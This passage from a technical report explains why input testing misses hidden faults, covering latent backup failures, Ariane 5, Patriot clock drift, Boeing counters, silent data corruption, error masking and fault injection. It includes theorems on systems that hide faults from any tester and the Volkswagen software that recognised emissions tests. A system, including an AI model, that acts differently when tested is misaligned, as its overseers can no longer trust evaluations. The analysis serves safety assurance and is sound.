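Suppose the car crashes on every snowy trip and on no others, so $L = 1$. Suppose also that one test run in a thousand is snowy, while the buyer has snow on 90% of trips. On a scale where 1 means a crash on every trip, the bound is about 0.20 after 100 runs, about 0.011 after 2,996 and about 0.00001 after 10,000. The tester needs 2,996 runs for a 95% chance of at least one snowy run, by the same arithmetic as the $3/n$ rule, since $(\ln 20)/0.001$ is just under 2,996. For a 99% chance, the tester needs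 4,606.

A test can include a triggering input and still miss the fault, because the fault may not occur every time. If one run in 1,000 is snowy and the car crashes on only one snowy run in a hundred, a crash in snow occurs once in 100,000 runs on average, and the tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Running more tests can still reveal this kind of fault.

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ equals 1, so the bound stays at $\delta L/4$ however large $m$ is. In the snow example this is 0.225. Srivastava writes about inputs, not internal conditions, but the proof works for anything the tester might draw, so the pair $(\mathbf{x}, c)$ can be treated as the input. Every test then draws a pair with $c = c_0$. A fault that causes failures only in other conditions therefore has $\varepsilon = 0$, and $\delta$ is the share of real use in which it causes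 failures. The bound thus applies to the dead brake channel as well as to the missing snow.

Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the car has the version of the snow fault that crashes it on every snowy trip. After 2,996 clean runs, that estimate should fall to about 1 in 2,000. If the engineer also thinks there is a 1% chance that the backup brake is dead, that estimate should stay at 1% after any number of runs, because a car with a dead backup brake passes every run just as often as a sound one.

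None of this makes it likely that a given system has a hidden fault. Srivastava constructs worst cases and says explicitly that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. A sensible starting figure for the backup, whether 1% or one in a billion, has to come from knowledge of the design, the factory and the maintenance record.

### Choosing the inputs cleverly

The theorem applies to a tester who draws inputs at random. The search methods described earlier often find failures much sooner because they use each near miss to choose the next input.

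Srivastava's second theorem is about systems with no near misses. It scatters the triggers over the input space with a hash function, which assigns each input a number that looks random. The answers to earlier queries then contain no clue to where the triggers are. Each new query, however the tester chooses it, has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, so $m$ queries find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The expected error in the worst case is at least

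$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $L = 1$ and 100 queries, this comes to 0.000225, far below the 0.20 for random draws. The guaranteed error is smaller because scattered triggers are on average no more common in real use than in the tests, so $\varepsilon$ replaces $\delta$. Adaptive querying still does not remove the barrier in the worst case, and Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testers gain on less adversarial systems.

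Even a clever search cannot find a fault with no failing inputs, although this second bound is zero at $\varepsilon = 0$. If two systems respond identically to every input the tester can supply, any strategy for choosing inputs produces the same inputs and responses for both. By the earlier argument about adding the two errors, the estimate is off by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of the systems.

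Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a system can be unsafe on every input it receives in use and still look safe to any tester who has realistic computing power and sees only inputs and outputs. For systems that might hide faults in any of these ways, Srivastava recommends combining tests with design constraints, inspecting the system's internals and monitoring it in use.

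### A backup that nobody checks

Suppose a car's primary and backup brake channels each fail at random at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ per hour, or about once in 11 years of continuous running. If the primary fails, the driver gets a warning, brakes with the backup and has the car repaired. If the backup fails, nobody notices until the next check. The danger is that the primary will fail while the backup is already dead.

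Just after a check the backup works, and $t$ hours later it is dead with probability of about $\lambda t$. Averaged over a checking interval of $T$ hours, it is dead for a fraction $\lambda T/2$ of the time. The rate of the dangerous event is the primary's failure rate times this fraction:

$$\lambda\times\frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{\lambda^2 T}{2}.$$

With a check every 10 hours, this rate is $5\times10^{-10}$ per hour. If nobody checks the backup over 10,000 hours, the rate averages about $5\times10^{-7}$ per hour, a thousand times higher. But in scenario tests with a healthy primary, both cars stop for the same pedestrians at the same distances. The difference in safety comes from the checking interval, which the simulation does not include.

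Adding random brake failures to the simulator would not be enough to fix this. Suppose each crossing lasts ten seconds and starts with both channels working. The reset then acts as a perfect check every ten seconds, and the formula gives about $1.4\times10^{-13}$ per hour, which is 3.6 million times too low for the car with the unchecked backup. The simulator has to start the right proportion of runs with the backup already failed, and the tester can only get that proportion from a calculation like the one above.

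Road testing would take a long time to show a difference between the two cars. If testers ran ten cars of each type for 10,000 hours each, or 100,000 hours per type, they should expect 0.05 dangerous events with the unchecked backup and 0.00005 with the checked one. Both trials would most likely end without a dangerous event.

Aircraft engineers therefore calculate this risk instead of waiting to observe it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines exposure time as the period between one confirmation that a part works and the next. It multiplies the failure rate by the whole exposure time rather than half of it, which doubles the figures above to $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$. The target for catastrophic failures is on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. If the remaining component fails at $10^{-5}$ per hour, the guidance limits the probability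 of the hidden failure to $10^{-4}$, and a check every 10 hours meets that limit exactly.

The guidance also limits the probability of the hidden failure alone, normally to 1 in 1,000. In one of its worked examples, two failures have a joint probability of only one in a billion per flight, but the design still does not comply because the hidden one's probability is 4 in 1,000. The unchecked brake channel, at 1 in 10, would be far over the limit. The FAA introduced these requirements in its 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*. According to the rule, earlier regulations did not prevent the certification of an aeroplane with a hidden failure that could cause a catastrophe in combination with another failure. The agency attributes some past accidents and incidents partly to insufficient standards for such failures.

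A check can only find the defects it covers. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a term to a backup's average unavailability for defects that were there from the start and that the periodic test does not cover. If one backup channel in 1,000 has such a defect, the backup is unavailable about 0.105% of the time even with a check every 10 hours. The rate of the dangerous event then rises from $5\times10^{-10}$ to about $10^{-8}$ per hour, and checking more often would hardly reduce it.

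### Is a fault that never causes a failure harmless?

A fault that has never made the system fail can still matter, because a clean record shows only that the fault has caused no failure *so far*, in the conditions that people have tried. Conditions change when parts wear out, when owners install updates, and when a company puts a component that works well into a new product. If a fault causes no failure in any condition the system will ever meet, it adds nothing to the sum for $P_{\text{total}}$, and engineers have little reason to look for it.

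The European rocket Ariane 5 is the standard example. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where the software had worked well.

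The software converted a number called the horizontal bias to an integer, with no protection if the number was too large. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that physics limited the values or that the safety margin was large. On Ariane 5's trajectory the horizontal bias became too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.

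The calculation was not needed at that point. It belonged to a function that aligns the unit before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, the function had to keep running briefly after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different, so it did not need the feature, but the developers kept it for commonality with the earlier rockets.

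Some inputs would have exposed this fault, unlike the dead brake channel. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test could have done so, with the unit on a turntable and simulated acceleration signals from the predicted flight. Nobody ran that test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the failing inputs were outside the tested space.

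The engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, including the planned trajectory, disturbed trajectories and equipment failures, but these used software models in place of the two real inertial units. The faulty code never ran in these simulations, so repeating them could not have triggered the fault, although it was easy to expose on another test rig. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board Report* (1996), likewise concluded that extensive reviews and tests had not included adequate analysis and testing of the inertial system.

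Ariane 5 also had a backup inertial unit, running and ready to take over, but it used the same software as the active unit, and the two stopped almost simultaneously. The two-channel calculation multiplied two probabilities as if the channels failed independently, an assumption that may not hold. If one primary failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the backup, the car loses both channels at a rate of at least $10^{-7}$ per hour. That rate is 200 times the figure for the car with a check every 10 hours, and no schedule of checks will reduce it. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

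### Can any condition become an input?

A more technical objection is that the line between $\mathbf{x}$ and $c$ is arbitrary. Once the simulator has switches for the brakes, like the one suggested earlier, the loss of both channels is an ordinary failing input, rare but findable. This is correct, and engineers do add such switches. In *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023) write that falsification focuses on the input space, while fault injection, the deliberate insertion of faults, also assumes that faults are present inside the system. They see combining the two as one of the most straightforward ways to make fault injection more systematic. *Fault Injection Testing MIL*, from the car-industry standards organisation ASAM, points out that when software already has a fallback mode for a fault, the fault is just "another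 valid input" to that software.

But a tester can only do this with conditions that someone has thought to list. ASAM gives the example of a cruise control whose distance sensor fails while the car follows another at 40 metres. The engineer works out from the sensor's electrical characteristics that the software would probably receive either zero or "not a number", and tests both. Neither test would show what happens if the sensor instead freezes at 40 metres while the car in front brakes. The engineer could easily add that case once somebody had thought of it. The FAA warns that exhaustive testing of complex aircraft systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all their states.

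The list also grows quickly when faults combine. If each of 30 components can be either working or broken, there are 435 ways for exactly two to be broken and over a billion combinations in all. Each combination needs its own sample of pedestrians. Farooqui and Sangchoolie consider exhaustive fault injection impractical, partly for this reason and partly because most runs would contribute little to the safety analysis.

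The tester must also be able to set the condition. ASAM notes that tests on a software model cannot simulate faults in components outside the model, only the effects that engineers expect those faults to have. If engineers expect the wrong effects, the test is wrong too. Age is also hard to set, because a computer must run continuously for more than a year to reach 10,000 hours of uptime. Engineers may be able to set its clock forward, but that does not reproduce the other effects of running that long, such as leaked memory or worn contacts.

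Mahran's theory of evaluation defines inputs broadly, but it has to set the same limit. It covers systems that choose their outputs partly at random by counting the random seed as part of the input. It excludes state that a system carries from one query to the next, such as a cache written between queries, because the same input could then get different replies. A clock that drifts with uptime is this kind of state.

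Listing conditions and testing each of them does shrink the unknown part of the sum. What remains is

$$P(\text{unlisted})\times P(\text{failure}\mid\text{unlisted}),$$

where "unlisted" stands for every condition that nobody listed or could set. The second factor could be as high as 1, so the only safe limit on this product is $P(\text{unlisted})$ itself. A tester cannot estimate that from runs in the listed conditions, however many there are. Any estimate has to come from knowing how people built and maintained the system, or from observing it in service.

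## Which real faults stay invisible to input tests, and how common are they?

Accident investigations, aviation directives and data-centre records describe many faults that ordinary testing missed. They often show what the testers held fixed and why the tests found no failures. The failing inputs may have been rare, the tests may have left them out, or the fault may have depended on a condition that never changed during testing. All the faults described here were eventually found, and nobody can count those still unnoticed, so most figures for how common such faults are can only be lower limits.

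### Clocks and counters

On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Investigators for the US Congress traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time (GAO, *Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted this count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. The radar searched for the Scud only within a calculated region of the sky, the range gate, and this error shifted the gate by about 687 metres. The system could no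 longer track a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running, and the Dhahran battery had been on for more than 100 hours.

By the same arithmetic, the gate would have been off by about 11 centimetres one minute after a restart. Engineers could have simulated a million Scud attacks on a freshly started battery, along any missile path, without this fault causing a miss, because the error grew with uptime. Short runs also matched the intended use, since the Army had designed the Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours at one site.

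People found the drift by watching the system in service. Israeli crews recorded data from their batteries, and from these data the Patriot Project Office learned on 11 February that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Army officials assumed other crews did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Turning the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. GAO mentions an endurance test only among the steps that followed.

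Boeing's engineers found a similar fault in the 787 airliner during laboratory testing. In the Federal Register (2015), the FAA described a software counter in each generator control unit that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into failsafe mode. If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power in any phase of flight. The FAA did not give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit counter counting hundredths of a second would overflow after about 248.6 days.

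The four units had the same software and could have the same start time, so having four of them gave no protection. Ordinary flight simulation would not have helped either. A million simulated ten-hour flights, each starting from power-up, total ten million hours, but none reaches hour 5,952, when the counter overflows. The laboratory finding shows that testers can catch such faults if they examine uptime. The FAA told airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, at an estimated labour cost of $85 each time. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software instead.

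### Bugs that depend on timing

Software can give different results on the same input if its parts run in a different order. Suppose one thread of the car's program writes the pedestrian's two coordinates, one after the other, while a second thread reads them to decide whether to brake. If the second thread reads between the two writes, it gets one new coordinate and one old one, which together give a position where the pedestrian has never been. Programmers call this a race condition. If the gap between the writes lasts one microsecond in every ten-millisecond cycle, and the threads' relative timing varies randomly, a bad read happens about once in 10,000 cycles.

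Whether more testing finds the race depends on the test equipment. If the test computer's timing varies as it does in the car, the failure is rare, but repeating the same crossing can reveal it. If a simulator always runs the threads in the same harmless order, no test with a pedestrian will expose the race.

*Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) explains the names engineers give to these bugs. A Bohrbug appears reliably under a definite set of conditions, even if nobody yet knows what they are. A Mandelbug has such complex causes that it seems to appear at random. Race conditions are typical Mandelbugs, as are ageing-related bugs such as the Patriot's. A Heisenbug disappears or changes when someone tries to observe it. For example, adding a line of code to print a variable can change the timing enough to hide a race.

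In an analysis of 520 software faults from 18 NASA space missions, 61.4% were Bohrbugs, the kind a tester can reproduce, and 36.5% were Mandelbugs, including the 4.4% of all faults that were ageing-related. Reproducible bugs are easier to find and diagnose, so Mandelbugs may well make up a larger share of the faults still in the software than of the known ones.

Weiss and colleagues also tested a multithreaded pressure and temperature sensor of the type used in nuclear power plants. They found bugs that had been in the code for years. Combining input values in pairs quickly exposed several Bohrbugs. The hardest bug to detect and analyse was a deadlock, in which two software components each waited for the other. They found it only when they tested the components together.

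### Processors that miscalculate

A defective processor can give a wrong answer without any sign of an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Two 2021 papers, one from Google and one from Meta, brought the problem to wide attention. Google's *Cores that don't count* reports that a small subset of the company's processors gave wrong results on some rarely used instructions. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes a fault that occurred when a data-centre application decompressed files, and that left rows missing from a database.

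Later figures suggest that these faults are common by hardware standards. Meta (2025) reports them in about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for random bit flips from cosmic rays. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, chip makers aim for at most 100 defective parts per million in commercial products and close to none in cars. The rate in data centres is ten times the commercial target, but it may not apply to car chips, whose makers have a stricter target.

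Here, the chip is the condition that stays fixed across tests. A team that tests its software on one machine has a 99.9% chance of using a sound one, and no input to that machine will show what the software would do on a defective one. If the team drew machines at random from the fleet, defective chips would become a rare event in its sample. It would need about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of including a defective one, and would still have to run something that triggers the defect.

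That last step is difficult because the same instruction with the same inputs can give a right answer one moment and a wrong one the next. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *ITHICA* by forcing one signal in a simulated processor to stay at "ready". Their program loads a number from memory, then does the same multiplication with it twice. The first multiplication starts before the number arrives, so it uses zero instead. By the second, the number has arrived and the answer is correct.

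They then inserted checks into ordinary programs, mostly by running an instruction twice and comparing the results. These programs identified 100 defective servers among more than 3,000 suspect or known-defective ones from Google's fleet. Only one of the 100 failed a test of a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences, and sometimes only on a whole program. Whether a fault appeared depended mostly on the sequence of instructions around the vulnerable one, and less on its inputs or how often it ran. The added checks also found 39% more defective servers than checking only the final outputs of the same programs, which means the output checks must have missed many errors.

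Training a large AI model exposes these defects because thousands of processors work on one calculation for months. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta counted six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The training error jumped sharply in the first two runs, but the next two ran normally. The error jumped again in four later runs, at different steps. The engineers suspected the hardware because a software bug would usually have appeared at the same step each time.

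Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective processors. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the exact workload that had triggered the alert, some devices gave a wrong result every time, while the one that failed least often did so once in 100 million replays. A tester would need about 300 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing that device fail.

Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the cases, and 40% appeared around a year after the processors went into service. A chip that passes today may therefore fail later, and testing it on other inputs now will not show whether it will. The 23 devices are a small sample from one company, and the timing probably depends on the processors' workload and temperature.

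### Backups that have already failed

The car industry has a measure of how well a design exposes latent faults, the hidden ones that become dangerous only in combination with another fault. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard introduced earlier, defines this latent-fault metric as

$$\text{LFM} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{latent}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}-\lambda_{\text{single}}}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{total}}$ is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware, $\lambda_{\text{single}}$ is the rate of faults that can violate the safety goal on their own, and $\lambda_{\text{latent}}$ is the rate of latent faults. Safety requirements are graded by strictness from A to D, and the target is at least 60% for level B, 80% for level C and 90% for level D.

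In the earlier example, each brake channel fails $10^{-5}$ times per hour, and only the backup's failures go unnoticed. Neither failure is dangerous alone, so the metric is $1 - 10^{-5}/(2\times10^{-5})$, or 50%, which misses even the target for level B. If a self-test caught 90% of backup failures in time, the latent rate would fall to $10^{-6}$ per hour and the metric would rise to 95%, which meets the target for level D.

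Engineers calculate this figure from the design and the failure rates of its parts, so a million crossings without incident would not change it. It is a ratio, so a high score does not guarantee a low risk. If every part failed ten times as often, the score would stay the same. The standard therefore sets a separate target for the overall rate of dangerous hardware failures.

The Boeing 787 also had a latent fault of this kind. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the function that checks whether flight data are out of date could stop working after 51 days of continuous power, without any warning to the crew. If a switch in the aircraft's data network also failed, old readings could appear as current ones, and both pilots could see the wrong airspeed, altitude or attitude. A test would have revealed this only if it combined more than 51 days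 of continuous power with a failed switch, whatever weather or pilot actions it covered. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals, which affected an estimated 196 US aircraft.

A broken sensor is usually easier to test for than a dead backup brake, which changes none of the software's inputs while the primary brake works. As with the cruise control described earlier, a tester can feed the software the numbers that the broken sensor would produce. But redundancy can hide a sensor fault too. If the car has three distance sensors and uses the middle reading, one dead sensor may have no visible effect until a second one fails.

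### Software that recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency described the software in its notice of violation of 18 September 2015, which covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The software recognised the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

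The official test runs a car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, with nobody steering. The test therefore left out the inputs that caused failures, even though they included almost all normal driving. The cars would have passed however many times the schedule was repeated. Researchers from West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

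A tester could have exposed this behaviour by varying the driving because, unlike the Patriot's clock fault, it needed no change in the car's internal condition. But software designed to recognise a test can use any difference between the test and real use, and the tester may not know which one it uses. Adding steering movements to the official schedule might have exposed this version of the software but not another that checked for something else.

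### How errors disappear before the output

In all these cases, something went wrong without showing in the tests. Software researchers have measured how often this happens on a smaller scale, when a program runs faulty code and still gives the right answer. In 1992 Jeffrey Voas set out three conditions that a test must meet to reveal a fault. The program must execute the faulty code, the code must corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption must propagate to the output. The chance that a random test reveals the fault is the product of three probabilities:

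$$P(\text{reveal}) = P(\text{execute})\times P(\text{corrupt}\mid\text{execute})\times P(\text{propagate}\mid\text{corrupt}).$$

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how the last condition can fail. A program should add 2 to a positive number $x$ and then take the remainder after division by 4, but a programmer has written $3x$ instead of $x+2$. If $x$ is 4, the faulty program gets 12 and outputs 0, while the correct one gets 6 and outputs 2, so the test reveals the fault. If $x$ is 5, the faulty program gets 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes. If $x$ is 1, both versions get 3, so the fault doesn't produce a wrong value at any step.

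This fault shows up with every even number and no odd number, so a tester who tries positive numbers at random will probably find it within two or three runs.

The remainder hides errors because it turns many different values into the same one. *Squeeziness*, a measure that David Clark and Robert Hierons proposed, captures how much information an operation loses in this way. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, give it as

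$$S(f) = H(I) - H(O),$$

where $H(I)$ and $H(O)$ are the entropies of the operation's inputs and outputs. Entropy measures, in bits, how much someone learns on average from seeing a value. If an operation receives one of the 16 whole numbers from 0 to 15, all equally likely, its input entropy is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. The table compares four operations on these numbers. The last column gives the chance that replacing the correct number with a different one, chosen at random, leaves the output unchanged.

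| Operation | Output entropy (bits) | Squeeziness (bits) | Chance of hiding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Remainder after division by 4 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Is it at least 8? | 1 | 3 | 47% |
| Is it 15? | 0.34 | 3.66 | 87.5% |

An older measure divides the number of possible inputs by the number of possible outputs. It gives 8 for both yes-or-no questions, even though the second hides errors nearly twice as often. Abou Assi and colleagues report that squeeziness also predicts masking better than this ratio in experiments.

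Recording only "collision" or "no collision" discards more information than anything in the table. In the earlier example of 20 collisions in a million crossings, this verdict has an entropy of only about 0.0003 bits per run. It leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the car, including many errors that a more detailed record would show.

### Two studies of the same bugs

Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from six open-source Java projects, with the fix and the developers' tests for each bug. Two teams used it to measure masking and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

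Jahangirova and colleagues generated new tests that ran the faulty code, aiming for 1,000 per fault. They ran the faulty and corrected versions side by side and compared the values of their variables at matching points. Across 258,372 runs of individual methods, the small units of a Java program, the fault changed something visible outside the method in 139,010. In the other 119,362 runs, it never corrupted the program's state. They found no run in which an error arose inside the method and disappeared before the method finished.

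When Jahangirova and colleagues created artificial bugs by making small changes to correct code, the error failed to leave the method in 3.7% of runs, a higher rate than for real bugs. The way programmers fix real bugs may partly explain the difference. In about 35% of the methods with real bugs, the fix changed a return statement or added a condition that returned a result or an error directly, so little code could mask the error before the method returned.

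The results were different again for whole programs. The team ran the Closure Compiler, a tool that shortens JavaScript programs, on 5,070 files. These triggered 22 of its 132 bugs, in 528 runs. In 60 of those runs, or 11.4%, an error arose but the final output was correct. One bug accounted for 41 of the 60, and without it the share would be 5.8%, so 11.4% is a rough figure.

Abou Assi and colleagues used the projects' existing developer-written tests. For each of 395 bugs, they added one check for whether a test reached the faulty code and another for whether that code corrupted the program's state. They counted 930 tests that failed and 35,466 that passed even though the state was corrupt, or about 38 masked errors for every failure. In another 56,274 tests, the faulty code ran but did not corrupt the state. The Closure project accounts for most of these tests, and without it the ratio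 of masked errors to failures falls to about 7 to 1.

About 97% of the tests that corrupted the state still passed. Jahangirova and colleagues found that none did for single methods and 12% did for the whole compiler. The bugs are largely the same, so the difference must come mainly from the tests and how the researchers judged them.

The studies differ partly in what they count as visible. Jahangirova and colleagues compared all of the method's or program's output with the corrected version's, and counted any difference as a failure. A developer's test usually checks only a few results. If a bug corrupts a value that the test does not check, Abou Assi and colleagues count the error as masked, even if the wrong value remains at the end. Many of the tests also run the faulty code only incidentally, while checking something else.

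The size of the tested unit also matters, because a longer path gives an error more chances to disappear. Closure's tests run 734 different methods on average, while the Lang library's tests run nine. In a smaller experiment with two other programs, Abou Assi and colleagues traced 464 tests with masked errors. In every one, the error disappeared only after the faulty method had finished. This is consistent with the results of Jahangirova and colleagues, who found no masked errors within single methods.

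Like the developers' tests, safety tests of a complete car run a large system and check only a few requirements. Masking is therefore likely to be common in them, but figures from Java programs cannot show how common. Jahangirova and colleagues doubt that their results apply to other programming languages, and they list earlier studies with masking rates from 7.4% to 78%.

Both studies measure whether an error stays hidden in particular tests, which is much weaker than being invisible on every input. Every bug in Defects4J has already been found and comes with at least one failing test, so none of them is invisible on every input. If a fault stayed hidden in 97% of the tests that corrupted the state, about 100 such tests would still have a 95% chance of exposing it, assuming the tests were independent, whereas no number of crossings would expose the dead backup brake.

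## What does injecting faults add?

Switching off one of the car's brake channels and running the crossing again is a simple fault injection. In a simulator, switching off the primary channel shows whether the design lets the backup take over. No simulated injection can show that the backup on a real car has failed, because a simulated backup is always in the state the programmer gave it. Running the test on a real car also shows whether that car's backup still works, since the car will not stop if the backup is already dead. The test can therefore serve as one of the periodic checks described earlier.

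### The procedure

The tester begins with a fault model, the list of faults to consider. *DELFASE* (Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues, 2022) describes each fault by its type, location and start time. A data fault changes a value that one component sends to another, a timing fault delays it, and a hardware fault flips a bit or holds a signal at a fixed value. Most faults also need a size and a duration, such as three metres added to a distance reading for half a second.

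Where engineers inject faults depends on what exists at that stage of development. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), they usually inject faults into models early on, and later disturb the physical hardware through its pins, its power supply or radiation. They can also add software that corrupts values before or during the run. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a setup with real driving hardware in the test loop, in which testers delay sensor data, misalign the sensors and flip bits in the processors.

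The tester then runs the same scenario with and without the fault. Engineers call the fault-free run the golden run. Suppose the fault adds three metres to the car's measured distance from the pedestrian. If the car has already stopped, the wrong reading changes nothing. If the car brakes later than in the golden run but still stops in time, the fault has manifested without causing a failure. The fault might instead trigger a warning, crash the program or cause a collision.

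For the comparison to be fair, the fault must be the only difference between the runs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits inside language models to see how the errors spread. They kept the prompt fixed and made the model always choose its most probable next token, so any change in the answer came from the flipped bits.

### Inputs and faults in one search

In the earlier notation, fault injection, as Farooqui and Sangchoolie describe it, lets the tester choose both $\mathbf{x}$ and $c$ in $f(\mathbf{x}, c)$. The tester can therefore use it to estimate $P(\text{failure}\mid c)$ for conditions that a healthy test car never enters. Fault injection does not provide an estimate of $P(c)$, the share of real use spent in each condition.

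Hickey and Vlahopoulos, in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and alters the most promising test cases, to search scenarios and faults together. They simulated a military vehicle following another and corrupted its GPS position. An offset of 1.1 metres with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to make the mission fail. The combined error starts small but reaches about seven metres after a minute. The algorithm scored each run against a fault-free one, so it could distinguish clean missions from those the vehicle had barely completed and use these near misses to guide the search.

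### A second sensor that gave no protection

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) tested openpilot, software that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. In the simulations, the car started at 60 miles per hour behind another vehicle, which followed one of five speed patterns. The researchers corrupted data from the radar, the camera and the car's own sensors.

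The study ran two campaigns of 5,640 injections each. In the random campaign, each fault started at a random time and lasted until the end of the run. For the guided campaign, the study first identified when a particular command would be dangerous, such as accelerating when already too close to a slower car. Each fault was active only in the matching situation. A fault counted as manifested if it made the accelerator, brake or steering commands differ from those in the fault-free run. Following too closely, stopping for no reason and leaving the lane counted as hazards.

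| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Injections | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Activated | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Manifested | 3,656 | 5,275 |
| Caused a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Caused a hazard with no alert | 402 | 877 |

In the guided campaign, 35.8% of activated faults caused a hazard, compared with 29.0% in the random campaign. Rubaiyat and colleagues take this as a sign that guidance helps, though they want a larger experiment to confirm it. But about a third of the guided faults never became active, because the dangerous situation that would trigger them did not arise. As a share of all injected faults, the random campaign produced more hazards, 29.0% against 23.3%. The random faults could also last longer, so the comparison does not settle which method is better.

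The percentages also depend on the mix of faults. In 980 of the random injections, the researchers corrupted only the camera's distance measurement, and none of these caused a hazard. Without these injections, the random campaign's hazard rate would rise to 35%, almost the same as the guided campaign's. Neither campaign's rate is the probability that a real fault in openpilot would be dangerous.

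This version of openpilot received the distance to the car ahead from both the radar and the camera. Wrong camera distances did no harm because the software relied mainly on the radar. The most useful finding was that the camera was not a reliable backup. When the radar was wrong, a correct camera distance did not prevent collisions. Tests with healthy sensors could not have shown this, whatever the traffic did, because the two sensors would have agreed.

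However, some injections added rain, fog or snow to the camera images. A tester could cover these by varying the weather as an input, without putting a fault inside the system.

### Finding the dangerous moment

Many faults matter only at particular moments. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) studied two driving systems, Baidu's open-source Apollo and one from Nvidia. They defined 41 fault types, each corrupting one output of the software. One sets the accelerator to its maximum, for example, and another makes an obstacle disappear. Each simulated Apollo drive had 2,400 camera frames, which gives 98,400 combinations of fault type and frame. Testing every combination for a single drive would take 615 days at nine minutes per run.

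Most of these runs would be uneventful. The software recalculates its commands several times a second, so a fault in one frame is usually gone before it has much effect, and often there is nothing nearby to hit. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

Jha and colleagues therefore looked for moments when the car had little margin. They defined the margin as

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

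where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop. In one example, another vehicle changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. The injector then raised the accelerator command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. With a margin of 20 metres, the same fault might have done nothing.

To find such moments without simulating every fault, they trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the parts of the system affect one another. It predicted the car's motion just after a fault, from which they calculated the new margin $\hat\delta_{\text{do}(f)}$. They selected the faults that would turn a safe situation into an unsafe one:

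$$F_{\text{crit}} = \{f : \delta > 0 \text{ and } \hat\delta_{\text{do}(f)} \le 0\}.$$

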